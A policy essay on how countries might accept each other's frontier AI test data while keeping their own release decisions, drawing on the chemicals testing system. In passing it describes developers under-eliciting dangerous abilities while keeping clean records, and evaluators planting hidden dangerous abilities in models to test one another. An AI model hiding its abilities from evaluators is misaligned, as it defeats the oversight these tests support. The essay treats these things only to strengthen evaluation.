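A country can accept another country's release decision only if that country's government makes one, and under voluntary testing the developer usually decides. Two American proposals from 2026 differ on whether developers should keep that decision. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Institute for Security and Technology, 2026) reports that OpenAI proposed mandatory evaluations by CAISI but would not let CAISI block a release. The Institute also considers the plan harder to carry out than it looks, because its main requirements depend on prerequisites that OpenAI did not spell out.

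Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, went further on 30 November in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), which outlined a law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators embedded in companies, a speed limit on AI that improves itself, and control over the pace of the whole industry. Government agencies, or organisations they license, would test every frontier model for risks such as biological weapons, hacking and loss of control. *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026) reports that the government could block both a model's release and its use inside the company, through a defined procedure meant to prevent arbitrary or secret decisions.

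Such a law would produce official refusals and, in effect, permissions, which other countries could choose to accept. None of the five elements concerns test results from abroad, but licensing would allow a more modest kind of recognition. If the United States licensed METR and the EU authorised it too, METR could test a model once and report to both governments, and neither would have to accept the other's decision.

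Congress may not pass anything like this soon. Democrats take control of both houses in January, and their leaders have promised to make AI a priority. Stanton quotes a professor of public affairs who expects the administration to veto any regulation, and another academic who thinks some Republicans may cooperate. Amodei also has a commercial interest, since the law would bind Anthropic's competitors, but his main argument does not depend on that. He warns that a single careless company can put the public at risk even if all the others behave well. Similarly, if governments recognise each other's tests, one careless licensing authority could let a dangerous model through for all of them.

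### Accept the data, keep the decision

The chemicals system suggests a compromise for AI, in which countries accept each other's test data but not each other's decisions about release:

1. Evaluators can separate the record of a test from the judgement about what it means.
2. Countries can agree on how a careful evaluator works, even while the tests keep changing.
3. Inspectors can find out whether evaluators work that way.
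4. Repeating a sound test is wasteful.
5. Governments will want to draw different conclusions from the same evidence.
6. So countries should bind themselves to accept test data and keep their own release decisions.

Tests on fish record whether each fish is alive or dead, so the record is easier to separate from the judgement than it is in tests of AI agents. In the Network's third exercise, human markers and automated judges often counted agents' failures differently. Countries would therefore have to accept the full transcripts as data, rather than the scores, so that others could mark them again.

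Even full transcripts don't show what a model would have done with a better prompt. A pesticide company cannot easily make a chemical look harmless while following the guideline for fish tests, but an AI developer can put little effort into testing and still keep perfect records. Countries could therefore accept proof of a dangerous ability as final, but treat a failure to find one only as evidence that it is absent and remain free to test more thoroughly themselves.

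Agreement on good working practice looks easier to reach than agreement on tests. The chemicals system needs both, but its test guidelines last for many years, while AI benchmarks can stop being useful within months. Most of good laboratory practice is not specific to chemicals, and evaluators could adopt it now. The Network already recommends detailed records in its best-practice document. It could add a named person responsible for each evaluation, a quality team separate from the testers, and a minimum time for keeping records.

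Inspection would have to change more. A visit every ten years is far too rare when an institute may replace its methods several times in that period, and foreign inspectors could not attend a classified test. AI evaluators could, however, test one another in a way that patent offices cannot. One institute could train a model with a hidden dangerous ability, send the model to all the others without telling them what the ability is, and count how many find it. This would measure how well evaluators elicit abilities, which no inspection of their records can do, and it could be repeated every few months. However, a planted ability may be easier to find than one that nobody knows about.

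Repeating a study of a chemical is wasteful because it costs money and kills more animals without teaching anyone much. There is more reason to repeat work on AI, since a second team may find a weakness that would have endangered every country. A rule for AI should therefore require an institute to accept existing data but let it run further tests. Developers would like this less than a rule against repetition, because it would save them less time. Institutes would still not have to rebuild each other's tests, and could put that effort into different ones.

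Governments want to keep their own decisions, as the atrazine case shows, and Thurnherr and colleagues expect the same of Britain and the EU. But keeping those decisions may achieve little. Europe can keep atrazine off its own fields, but if Washington allows the release of an open-weight model, a European ban will not stop a criminal abroad from using it against a European hospital. A government also can't use its powers until it learns that something has gone wrong, and the World Internet Conference found that fewer than 30% of the 24 countries it assessed had fairly stable arrangements for reporting incidents and near misses.

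Even a country that cannot stop the harm would give something up by accepting the release decision as well. It would leave that decision to a government that answers to other voters and may have its own companies to promote. It would also give up measures that work at home, such as keeping the model out of its hospitals and government offices or requiring stronger safeguards from companies that sell it there.

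A country can decide for itself whether to follow another government's permission, but it often has no choice about a foreign refusal, as with the American block on Mythos 5 and Fable 5.
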